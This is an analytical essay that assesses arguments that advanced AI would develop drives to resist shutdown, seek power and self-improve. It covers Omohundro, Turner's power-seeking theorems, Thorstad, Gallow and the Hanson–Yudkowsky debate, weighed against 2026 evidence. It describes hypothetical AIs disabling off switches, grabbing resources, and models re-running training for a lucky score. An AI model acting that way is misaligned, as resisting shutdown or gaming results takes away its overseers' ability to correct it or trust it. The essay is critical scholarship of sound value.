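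The philosophers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober denied that Levins's trade-off is necessary. As Plutynski (2006) recounts, they defined a more general model as one that applies to more real systems, and a more realistic one as one that includes more of the variables known to matter. They showed that a model can be more realistic than another and just as general. Levins replied that he had been describing tendencies in how people build models, not classifying the models themselves. *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* traces the trade-off to the complexity of living things and our own severe limitations. Breadth alone doesn't count against the AI argument, so we have to look at what the argument leaves out to achieve it.

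Levins offered a good way to do this. Every model contains false simplifications, so he tackled the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways. If they agree, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. As he put it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". For example, he used three models of a species in an uncertain environment. One has a few distinct habitats, another has a continuous range of conditions, and the third follows a single gene with two variants. In all three, an uncertain environment favours species that can cope with a wide range of conditions.

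Agreement between models is much weaker evidence when they share a simplification. Levins discussed the claim that species that breed faster have smaller average populations. Both the standard equation for population growth and a more elaborate set of equations for many predators and prey imply it. But he traced both results to the breeding rate also controlling how quickly an overcrowded population crashes. Adding outside predators to the standard equation can reverse the result. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), where K is the number the environment can support, p is the death rate from predators and r is the breeding rate. With K at 1,000 and p at 0.1, raising r from 0.5 to 1 raises the population from 800 to 900.

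The theoretical work on AI drives looks more like this fragile result than the robust one. Omohundro, Benson-Tilsen and Soares, and Tarsney all used an agent that maximizes expected utility. Their agreement shows that the conclusion follows from that assumption in several ways, but not that it holds without the assumption. To show that, someone would need to derive the drives from a model of a quite different kind of machine, such as one that follows habits or copies people.

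Philosophers of psychology have a related dispute about functional analysis, which explains an ability by breaking it down into simpler abilities, without saying which physical parts provide them. Omohundro's account of the chess robot is an example. Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, argue that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism with some of the structure missing, and that it becomes a full mechanistic explanation once someone fills in the gaps.

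If they are right, the AI argument was unfinished in 2008, which is a milder criticism than calling it empty. Sketches can also be tested. *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana 2025) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Saul Sternberg showed people a list of numbers and then asked whether a given number had been on it. Someone who checks a list of six in order and stops at a match would check 3.5 entries on average when the number is there and all six when it isn't, so they should answer faster when it is there. People took equally long in both cases, so Sternberg concluded that they check the whole list every time. He could test this without knowing anything about neurons, but he still needed human subjects.

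Rumana also describes the disagreement over whether functional claims carry over from one kind of machinery to another. Some philosophers value these claims because they can hold for systems made of different parts. Jaegwon Kim's counterexample was jade, a name that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Both are tough and green, but a discovery about one need not hold for the other. "Goal-directed system" might be a name like this. A robot that calculates expected utility and a person who wants to finish a degree both pursue goals, but they may respond very differently to a chance to cheat.

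In his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel studied how scientists decide when a result carries over. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, by Trott, recounts Steel's main example, aflatoxins, which cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Testing them on people would be unethical. But choosing the right animal seems to require already knowing how humans respond, which would make the animal unnecessary. Steel called this problem the extrapolator's circle.

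Steel's solution was to learn the mechanism in the animal, then compare only the stages at which humans are most likely to differ. Mice, rats and humans begin to process aflatoxins in a similar way. At a later stage mice detoxify them very effectively, while rats and humans do not, so the rat is the better guide to humans. An observer in 2008 couldn't make such a comparison with the AI systems in question, because they didn't exist. Steel's method therefore couldn't justify applying lessons from humans or chess programs to them, though it could become useful once somebody built a system of the right kind. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, another philosopher's reply to Steel, suggests that some results may carry over without such a comparison.

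A mechanism doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, give the example of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Doctors expected these drugs to save lives after a heart attack because they thought extra beats raised the risk of sudden death. In a later trial of 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those who took one of two such drugs died of cardiac arrest or irregular heartbeats, compared with 1.2% of those on a placebo. A detailed story in 2008 about how an AI would come to resist shutdown could have been just as plausible and just as wrong. Critics who asked for a mechanism wanted something they could check, but they would still have had to check it before trusting the forecast.

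### A test for the reader

A reader can test whether an argument is stronger for naming no design by applying it to several designs that differ as much as possible. For each one, the reader tries to tell the whole story from the machine's first day of work to the harm, using only the argument's stated assumptions, and writes down every extra fact about the design that the story requires. Each of these facts is a hidden assumption that needs its own evidence. If there are none, the argument has left out nothing important.

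Carnot's limit passes easily because its proof is the same for a steam turbine, a petrol engine and a strip of metal that generates electricity with no moving parts. The argument about off switches also passes for planners like the librarian AI. For a program that catalogues books by copying human librarians, the argument needs a further assumption, either that the librarians would have disabled the switch or that learning to copy them has turned the program into a planner. For a theorem prover that can only write lines of proof, it needs some way for the program to reach the switch. An observer in 2008 could therefore count the lack of a named design in favour of the warning about planners, but not as evidence that the other two programs were dangerous.

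## Check whether machines that can be built meet the assumptions

The warning about off switches holds for a planner like the librarian AI, which has a goal in the outside world and always takes the action with the highest expected score. To apply the warning to real products, we have to assume that engineers will build something close enough to this planner for the warning to still hold. The early arguments included no mechanism, so nobody could check how close a product had to be.

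### Any behaviour maximizes something

Omohundro expected self-improvement to make machines consistent, so that they would meet the assumptions. But as Armstrong and colleagues noted, a complicated enough utility function fits any sequence of decisions. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, used this fact to show that consistency alone does not imply that a machine will protect itself.

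His construction works for any machine. It lists what the machine would do after every possible history of events, then defines a utility function that gives the machine one point each time it does what is listed, and no more points once it has done anything else. The machine always gets the highest possible score, so it counts as a perfect maximizer. For example, a robot whose motors follow a random number generator does nothing but twitch. If it twitches left, right and left again before somebody unplugs it, the function gives that history three points, and no other behaviour would have earned more. Nobody can take this robot's money through a cycle of trades, because it doesn't trade, and it does nothing to stop people from unplugging it.

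Now imagine a second robot that plans ahead to twitch as many times as possible. It has a reason to guard its plug, because an unplugged robot can't twitch. The two robots might behave identically until someone reaches for the socket. Both are consistent, so to tell them apart we have to know what produces the twitching, and a design-independent argument leaves out that kind of information.

Shah's trick depends on letting the utility function cover whole histories, including the robot's own movements. Omohundro's conclusions require a narrower kind of goal, one about how the world turns out. The theorem about circular preferences describes how to choose between uncertain outcomes if you already care about outcomes, so it doesn't show that a machine would have such a goal.

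Several people have replied to Shah. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that his argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between consistency and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that the connection is a pressure rather than a logical implication. Such a pressure could act, for example, on a machine that pursues goals in part of what it does and follows habits in the rest. Its goals would give it a reason to remove any habits that interfere with them, but its habits would give it no reason to keep them. The machine could therefore become more goal-directed over time. This is plausible, but only for a machine that starts out with some goals and can change its own habits.

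A better reply appeals to training. If trainers grade programs on how much money they have at the end, a program that pays to swap in circles, like the customer with the vouchers, will score poorly, so training will tend to remove the habit. Training on results would also weed out a robot that just twitched. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed machines, and Shah, who thinks people will probably build them, accepts reasons of this kind. But the prediction now depends on how people train AI systems, and the theorem adds very little to it.

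### The power theorem

Suppose a machine does care about outcomes, but we don't know which ones it prefers. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied which actions would be best for most goals. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model with a set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that gets the agent as much reward as possible over time.

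The earlier count of six possible rankings extends to any number of outcomes. Switching the agent off leads to one outcome, and staying on lets it choose among n others. If each outcome's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, and ties have probability zero, then each of the n + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be the best. Being off is therefore best with probability 1/(n + 1), and staying on is best with probability n/(n + 1), which is 90% when n = 9.

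This calculation assumes that staying on is free. Suppose instead that rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that avoiding the switch costs the agent 0.2, perhaps in time or effort. The chance that staying on is worth the cost c becomes (1 − c) − (1 − c<sup>n+1</sup>)/(n + 1), which gives these figures:

| Outcomes open to an agent that stays on | Chance that staying on is best if it is free | Chance if it costs 0.2 |
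|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 32% |
| 2 | 67% | 47% |
| 9 | 90% | 70% |
| 99 | 99% | 79% |

The last column never rises above 80%, however many outcomes we add, because one agent in five values being off at more than 0.8. Tarsney thinks the most interesting calculations would cover agents that have only a limited chance of gaining power and would lose a lot if they failed. He says the difficulty is justifying any particular spread of goals.

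Turner and colleagues proved a more general result that doesn't require independent draws. It considers all the ways of shuffling any given set of rewards among the states. If the futures available to an agent that stays on include a copy of those available to an agent that is off, then staying on is better under at least as many shuffles as being off is. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that values being off at 3 and can get at most 2 in a room on its left and at most 1 in a room on its right. This agent switches itself off, but if we swap the 3 with a 1 from the right-hand room, it goes right instead.

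They also defined power as the reward an agent can expect from a state, averaged across many possible goals. If each state's reward is drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, an agent that is off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. By this measure, staying on gives the agent more power, so it is the better choice under most goals.

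Turner and colleagues improved on Omohundro's argument by replacing a vague claim about most goals with one that anyone can check. They also showed that it doesn't rely on imagining that machines have human instincts. The new claim is about goals and maps of possible futures, and it includes no training process.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

Turner and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They expected later work to extend the theory from optimal policies to learned ones, and made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. Turner had also softened an earlier version of the result. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* describes one of its links between power and convergence as "a bit tautological", because both depended on the same variable.

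A trained system differs from an optimal policy in two ways. First, it is rarely optimal. Nobody has found the optimal policy for chess, let alone for running a company. A system with limited experience may never discover that it could stop people from switching it off.

The second difference, which I think matters more, is that trainers choose the rewards. Imagine a game that can last a million steps and rewards the player only for quitting at one particular step. If every step is equally likely to be the rewarded one, a player at step 436 does better to keep playing under about 99.96% of the possible reward schemes. But a developer who wants a program that quits at step 436 can reward it for quitting there, and the other 999,999 possible schemes don't make the training any harder.

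Turner went further in 2022 and argued that a trained system need not pursue its reward at all. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. A program that gets a reward for each book it catalogues might learn a fixed routine for cataloguing, a preference for tidy shelves, or a plan for getting more reward. These would look much the same in ordinary use, but they give the program different reasons, or none, to avoid being switched off. We'd have to study the training process or the program itself to find out which one it learned.

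*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its settings can direct it toward different outcomes. If far more outcomes require staying on than being off, most settings lead the agent to stay on. This covers agents that settle for a good enough result and some systems that learn from rewards. It brings the theory much closer to real machines, but developers don't choose settings at random. How often they end up with a dangerous setting depends on how well they can direct the system toward the outcomes they intend, which the theorem doesn't address.

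The details of a real machine can also produce a drive that no one would derive from its goal. Consider a chess program that searches through possible moves and learns from its wins. If it searches too widely, it may use up the computer's memory. The operating system may then shut down other programs, which frees memory and lets the chess program play better. Training could therefore teach it to search widely at the start of each game, and so to take resources from other programs, even though nothing in it represents those programs.

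This hypothetical case undermines the assurance that a chess program is harmless because it can only choose legal moves. It also gives Omohundro's argument little support, because the behaviour comes from a quirk of memory management, and a programmer could prevent it with a fixed limit on memory. Someone would have a decent chance of finding the problem by reading the code, but would have to guess where to look if they knew only that the program has a goal.

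### What random goals imply

Three philosophers have examined how much we can predict from the argument if we know nothing about an agent's goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and chooses her desires at random. Each way the world could turn out gets a desirability drawn independently of the others. The average is the same for all of them, and values above and below it are equally likely.

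Gallow proves that if Sia makes a single choice between two acts, she is just as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one of them would bring her money or keep her alive. This differs from the worked case above because the agent there could choose again after staying on, and Gallow found that such later choices matter. Suppose Sia can take a prize today and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow, and so on for ten days. If she cares only about which prize she gets, she should take the first only if it is the best of the ten, so she has a 90% chance of waiting.

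Similar reasoning gives Sia some bias towards keeping her desires. Suppose she will later choose between outcomes A and B. If she keeps her present desires, she will pick whichever she prefers. If she changes them, she will certainly pick A. She may also care whether she changed, so there are three possible results: keeping her desires and getting A, keeping them and getting B, and changing them and getting A. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she has a two-thirds chance of keeping her desires. Gallow also found a bias towards acts that leave less to chance.

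None of these is the same as a drive to survive. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play. Preferences for more options and for staying alive often coincide, but here they conflict.

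Gallow also distinguishes between being more likely to do something and being likely to do it. Someone who picks a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either. He concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false", and that it doesn't by itself support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. He assumes for the sake of argument that Sia's desires are random, but thinks we need evidence about which desires real systems will have, if they have any.

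Even the bias towards keeping desires is in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent that gives up a goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because the abandoned goal no longer gives it any reasons. I find this persuasive about what rationality requires, but less reassuring about behaviour. A planner that uses its present goals to evaluate a change to those goals before making it may still decide against it.

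Tarsney is more sympathetic to Omohundro. He treats a position as more powerful if it lets an agent bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities over outcomes. Under some idealization, a living agent can always do nothing and get whatever would have happened if it were dead. It also has other options, so survival is at least as good for any goal and better for some. The proof covers agents that maximize expected utility, whatever they value in the final outcome, as long as they don't object to seeking power itself.

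An agent's choice is harder to predict when neither position offers everything the other does. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position X, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a 1/3 chance. In position Y, it can give any one outcome a 1/2 chance, leaving each of the others with a 1/6 chance. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster is certain to succeed in X but has a 5/6 chance in Y. An agent that wants one particular outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it in X and a 1/2 chance in Y. Neither position is more powerful for both agents, so we can't predict which one an unknown agent will choose unless we know which sort of goal it is likely to have.

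Most real choices involve trade-offs like this, though near-absolute power would let an agent achieve almost any goal. Tarsney thinks the claim about power is much less predictive in a world where even the strongest agents have rivals and must give up a lot to seek power. He also points out that one agent's power needn't reduce anyone else's. If friends ordering pizza would all go along with whatever any one of them suggested, each has complete power over the toppings. He doesn't argue that the goals of actual AI agents will be anything like random.

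Thorstad is the most critical of the three. He listed five challenges to such theorems in a 2024 working paper and develops three of them in his 2026 paper. One is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that their agents would take resources at others' expense. Thorstad thinks an agent that already aimed to disempower people would probably resist being switched off, but that this doesn't show an agent would have that aim.

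His second challenge replaces the off state with a place he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters can never leave, but it can move among many harmless states, such as counting different sheep. If the earlier agent has nine outcomes available when it stays on and 90 in Dreamland, the same arithmetic gives staying on a 9/99 chance of being best, about 9%, compared with 90% before. If the theorem is a good guide to real agents, developers can solve the problem by adding enough of these harmless states. But if a sensible agent would see those states as much the same, counting options is not a good guide to what it would do.

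A defender could answer that the futures open to a running machine differ in ways that matter to many goals, while the sheep don't. That seems right to me, but it requires us to say which differences an AI is likely to care about, and counting options was supposed to make that unnecessary.

Thorstad's third challenge is about how goals arise. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers describes a possible person who prefers robbery, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do greatly increases the number of swaps that favour a crime, yet hardly affects the chance that he commits one. He argues that a superintelligence could likewise learn reliably, even from imperfect training data, that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity.

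The comparison helps with the counting argument but may be too comforting about AI. We have observed many people with ordinary upbringings, so we know they seldom rob old ladies. In 2008 nobody knew whether training a powerful machine would work as reliably. Thorstad has shown that we need evidence about training, and he has some reason to expect it to be good, but the comparison can't provide it.

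Another, more basic objection concerns what it means to promote a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's version of the thesis needs an account of this, and doubts that the existing accounts support a dangerous kind of convergence.

### Designs with different motives

Some critics in the AI field thought the early writers did have a design in mind. Ben Goertzel, who builds AI systems and helped run the 2009 survey of AGI specialists, made this kind of criticism in a 2010 blog post about the Singularity Institute. He accepted that a mind picked at random from all possible minds probably wouldn't care about people, but replied that no one proposed to build an AI that way. He expected developers to build particular kinds of minds, which they could teach among people. He wanted to learn about the dangers by experimenting with early systems, because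 he doubted that theory could settle the matter beforehand.

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) described in detail the design he thought the frightening scenarios assume without saying so. He called this class of system canonical logical AI. Such a system stores explicit statements about the world, reasons from them by logic, and has a separate component that holds its goals and maximizes expected utility. Loosemore took the prospect of powerful AI seriously, and had written a chapter with Goertzel arguing that an intelligence explosion is probable.

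Loosemore's alternative, swarm relaxation, uses a large number of simple elements that keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. An individual element may have no clear meaning. The system's motives are also spread across the elements, so no single line of code contains a goal that could go badly wrong. Loosemore counted no working examples of the logical kind at or near the human level, and about seven billion of the swarm relaxation kind, because he counted people as examples.

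The title refers to an AI that is told to maximize human happiness and decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore objected that a machine clever enough to be unstoppable would know that its reasoning could go wrong. If its programmers protested, it ought to take that as evidence of an error. It would dismiss the protest only if it treated its conclusions as infallible, which contradicts what it knows about itself. He thought a badly designed logical AI would notice the contradiction and rebuild itself as the safer kind.

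This is a good objection to scenarios about an AI that aims to do what its programmers meant, but not to scenarios about one that aims only to raise dopamine levels. Such a machine could recognize that its programmers had meant something else and have no reason to change what it does. Likewise, someone who learns that her parents taught her chess to improve her arithmetic isn't making a mistake if she keeps playing for fun. A reply to Loosemore on the forum LessWrong also argued that the published scenarios were only illustrations. Developers might guard against each of them and still miss others nobody had thought of.

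Loosemore's argument about design was stronger. Today's neural networks resemble his second class much more than his first, since their knowledge and behavior are spread across huge numbers of connections. He was right that this makes it unsafe to assume they would pursue a single goal regardless of the consequences. But humans, his seven billion examples of the second class, also resist being killed, and some have seized countries. A design with many competing motives may therefore have the drives in a weaker form, or only in some circumstances, and we would have to examine such systems to find out.

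### Tools, services and agents

The assumption that advanced AI will pursue goals at all was also open to question. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps. It works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. A better version would find better routes, but nothing would lead it to take over the car. Karnofsky thought a very advanced AI could work the same way, calculating which action would best serve some purpose and then explaining the result to a person.

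Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed a related idea in a 2019 report, suggesting that general AI could arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents and another design circuits. Some would develop new services, so the collection could improve quickly and come to do anything a single superintelligent agent could. No service would need a long-term goal of its own.

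Both proposals show that great ability doesn't logically require an agent with goals in the outside world. A route planner sometimes plans better than any person, but it has no goal for what happens after it displays the route. The early argument therefore needs a further premise, that people will build the kind of system it describes.

The best reason to accept this premise is commercial. A tool that finds 500 faults in a program each day needs somebody to read its suggestions and carry them out. An agent that repairs the faults itself saves that person's wages and can work overnight. Keeping a person in charge also may not achieve much. If people carry out a plan they don't understand, the machine has nearly as much influence as if it acted directly. If they understand and approve the plan, they may see little point in carrying it out by hand. An observer in 2008 could have foreseen this,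 since firms already used trading programs that did more than give advice.

In 2025, Tarsney doubted that every sufficiently capable system must be an agent, but thought that people would choose to build agents because they can replace human labour. A language model on its own isn't much of an agent, but he described how developers turn it into one. A user states an objective in ordinary words and the model draws up a plan. Software then carries out the plan, and the system revises it as the results come in.

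OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now sell these agents, and customers give them software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The tool objection has failed as a forecast of what companies would build. Drexler's picture has held up somewhat better, because a customer usually gives an agent a limited job, and several agents often share the work.

These products meet the argument's assumption that a machine can plan and act in the world, but they don't necessarily meet its assumption about goals. An agent that spends six hours repairing a program has to keep working until it finishes, but it needn't have the goal of staying on afterwards. It might also stop halfway if someone asks it to, because its developers rewarded that during training. People can now test whether agents do this reliably.

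## Ask what the argument rules out

An experiment on an AI agent can support the argument about drives only if some results would count against it. An observer in 2008 should therefore have asked what advanced AI would never do if the argument were right, and whether anyone could check this before the AI was too powerful to correct. A very broad claim can be easy to refute, so the argument's breadth does not by itself explain the lack of a clear answer, although critics often blame it.

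### Scope and precision

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper held that a claim is more testable the more it rules out. A claim rules out more when it has wider scope (it covers more cases) or greater precision (it allows fewer outcomes in each case).

Popper used orbits as an example. A single comet on a long, thin ellipse would refute the claim that all bodies with closed orbits move in circles. It would not refute the narrower claim that all planets move in circles, or the less precise claim that all bodies with closed orbits move in ellipses. Giving up either scope or precision makes a claim safer, so someone who wants a testable claim should want as much of both as possible.

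Carnot's limit covers every heat engine and gives an exact maximum efficiency for each pair of temperatures, so one engine that exceeded the maximum would refute it. Omohundro's claim about AI drives is similarly broad but much less precise. He didn't specify how capable a system must be before the drives appear, how strong they will be, or what a designer has to do to counteract them.

Omohundro could have been precise without naming a design. For example, he could have claimed that any program that plans at least ten steps ahead, and that nobody has trained to accept being switched off, will disable its off switch in more than half of the trials in which doing so raises its expected score by a tenth. This claim covers both neural networks and theorem provers, but one laboratory could refute it in a week once such programs existed. It is less likely to be true than what he wrote because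 it could be wrong in more ways, and for the same reason its success would have been impressive.

### Hanson's demand for nearby tests

Hanson asked for something less strict than an attempt at refutation. In a blog post of 3 December 2008, *Test Near, Apply Far*, he argued that people should try a new general concept on familiar cases before they use it on distant ones. Inventing concepts is easy, he wrote, and "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said yes, but that anyone with doubts should test the markets on topics that produce many similar forecasts in a short time. Likewise, someone who thinks a new kind of matter fills the huge voids in the distant universe should ask where to find or make some nearby.

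Yudkowsky asked Hanson how he would have dealt with the arrival of human intelligence using only concepts testable beforehand. Hanson replied that it was hard to guess what evidence an observer would have had, and that some might not have had enough to do a decent job. This concession matters because people who follow his rule could miss the biggest event in their planet's history. But it doesn't show that untested concepts would have worked better. An observer of early apes could have invented one theory that predicted they would take over the world and another that predicted they would stay in the trees.

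The next day, in *Underconstrained Abstractions*, Yudkowsky answered at greater length. He said he used concepts he could check against history when possible, but that this was one method among several. He also argued that passing such a check can mean less than it seems. His example was an economic theory in which new ideas come from combining old ones, say three at a time. A hundred ideas give 161,700 combinations and a thousand give more than 166 million, so there are always far more ideas than researchers can explore. If economic history fits this theory, that supports only the claim that there are more ideas than people can explore, because any other formula with that consequence would fit just as well.

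Hanson replied that he had never asked for verification, only for some vetting. He preferred concepts from fields like growth economics, where hundreds of researchers had spent decades comparing theories with one another and with data. Yudkowsky asked how many new assumptions someone could add to a standard model before it no longer counted as vetted. He pointed out that Hanson's model of an economy with intelligent machines omitted the possibility of machines that think faster than people.

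Both had a point. Yudkowsky was right that Hanson had no clear rule for when a concept counts as vetted, and that a concept can pass a test that hardly constrains it. These problems are reasons to design better tests, but they don't excuse a concept that has passed none. In *Vet Abstractions*, a later post, Hanson called the use of untested concepts his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. He suggested finding examples of a concept and checking which general claims hold for them, and comparing the conclusions people reach when they apply related concepts to the same case.

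An observer in 2008 could have tested the drives this way. Textbooks already described programs that learn by trial and error to find rewards on a small grid of squares. If one square switched the program off for the rest of the round, and the program learned to take a longer route around it, the claim about self-protection would have passed a small test. The observer could then have repeated the experiment with other learning methods and with programs that copy a human player. These experiments couldn't have settled what a superintelligence would do, but they could have shown whether the tendency appears in many kinds of programs or only in those that learn from reward.

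### The futures that Yudkowsky excluded

Yudkowsky did say what would count against him on one subject, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and each improvement makes the next easier. He expected this to cause a sudden local jump in ability, which he and Hanson called "FOOM". On the same day as Hanson's post about testing, he published *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, which listed three courses that AI might take if his analysis was right and three that it shouldn't. A later blog post that scores their debate, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, quotes him as saying that by "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

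| Course of events | Yudkowsky's view in 2008 | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers with little insight build a mind less capable than themselves. It improves itself to the level of a very smart human, then far beyond. | Possible, and the main nightmare | Has not happened |
| Researchers push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability, though it can't redesign itself. | Possible but unlikely, and a partial "hit against me" | Happened, roughly |
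| Programmers with deep insight build an AI that makes only provably safe changes to itself. | Possible, and the one good route | Has not happened |
| A self-modifying AI climbs from stupidity to the level of a very smart human, then stops. | Excluded | Has not happened |
| Researchers push an AI past very smart humans. It never understands its own workings, and keeps improving smoothly without an explosion. | Excluded | Partly happened, still undecided |
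| Many specialized AIs trade knowledge and skills. They take off together with the economy around them, and no single AI can do everything. | Excluded | Some parts happened, others did not |

The smooth rise to average human ability is the clearest result, and it counts against Yudkowsky. For more than a decade, researchers improved neural networks by giving them more computing power, more data and better training. The networks learned to write, program and answer questions about as well as an ordinary person, or better, without redesigning themselves. They still have gaps. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, though that standard is higher than average human ability.

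How much this smooth rise should count against Yudkowsky's theory depends on how unlikely he thought it was. Suppose someone in 2008 gave equal credence to Yudkowsky's view and Hanson's, and thought the rise had a 15% chance if Yudkowsky was right and a 50% chance if Hanson was. Seeing it should lower their credence in Yudkowsky's view from 50% to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.50), or about 23%. If they had put the first chance at 40%, their credence would fall only to 44%. Yudkowsky gave no number, so his supporters and critics can still disagree about how far credence in his view should fall.

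### The exclusion that is still undecided

Most boldly, Yudkowsky ruled out that researchers could push an AI past very smart humans without setting off an explosion. The best evidence about this comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold each year. That is very fast, but it is steady growth over years rather than a jump within weeks.

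The trend doesn't depend much on how METR estimates the difficulty of each task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons are much less certain. One kind of error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

According to Kinniment and colleagues, models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. They do worse at tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

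This unevenness matters because Yudkowsky expected the explosion to start once an AI could work on the theory of AI as human researchers do. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested something close to this. They gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a training technique as good as one humans had recently published, which the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's produced no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better score by chance. Newer models that already knew of the human technique still couldn't match its results.

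*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. These results suggest that the condition Yudkowsky set hadn't been met by autumn 2026, at least in public models. If so, the absence of an explosion doesn't refute him yet.

AI had nevertheless begun to speed up its own development. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports METR's main finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. Outsiders can't easily judge the evidence because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential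 RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times.

Cotra tried to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. She estimated that AI has made them two to three times as quick at finding better algorithms. She assumed that computing power for experiments matters about as much as researchers' labour. In the simplest model of this kind, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it requires nine times as much labour. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she arrived at about ten times.

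This calculation combines the two approaches from 2008. The formula comes from standard growth economics, the field where Hanson told Yudkowsky to look. But Cotra interprets the result as each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and says that a team of ten people couldn't achieve as much. Yudkowsky had made the same objection to Hanson's habit of adding up all labour as one quantity, arguing that a hundred times as many people don't achieve what the same people would in a hundred times as long.

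If the speed-up compounds, Cotra says, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. We may therefore soon find out whether Yudkowsky was right about what he ruled out. He would be wrong if AI systems took over every stage of AI research and progress then continued at much the same rate for several years. If progress instead jumped within weeks, he would be right about what happens after that point, even though he misjudged how researchers would reach it.

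### General minds and traded knowledge

The last row of the table is Yudkowsky's summary of what he took Hanson to expect from AI. Yudkowsky warned that he might have misrepresented Hanson, who thought software copies of human brains would probably come first. So Hanson shouldn't get all the blame or credit for that row.

Yudkowsky was right that the leading systems would be general. He had argued that a machine able to do something like biology research would need abilities it could also use to learn many other jobs, much as a country that can make toasters can probably make dishwashers. A single model now writes software, translates documents and works on mathematics. Specialized systems, each skilled in one field, haven't replaced it.

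Yudkowsky was much less successful at predicting how AI developers would share their work. He wrote in 2008 that a programmer starting a new AI project could buy data but not knowledge that another AI had already learned. He thought differences between designs made such knowledge very hard to trade, so an AI's improvements to itself would stay with that AI. He used this variety of designs to argue that one system would probably race ahead alone, though he allowed that AIs with the same design might share what they learned with a fair amount of work. Most of the field has since settled on similar designs. Developers now routinely start from a model that somebody else has trained, and some companies let anyone download theirs.

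The results are mixed. One course he considered unlikely happened, it is still unclear whether he was right to rule out another outcome, and his account of shared knowledge held up poorly. He deserves credit for making claims specific enough to check, which most people who wrote about the future of AI in 2008 did not do.

### What nobody forecast about drives

None of the six courses describes what an AI would want. Towards the end of the post, Yudkowsky said that an AI with random goals would turn the galaxies into something like paperclips. He added that if developers used pictures of smiling people to train an AI to value happiness, it would turn the galaxies into tiny smiling faces instead. These claims are about machines that can already rearrange galaxies, so they rule out nothing that a weaker machine might do.

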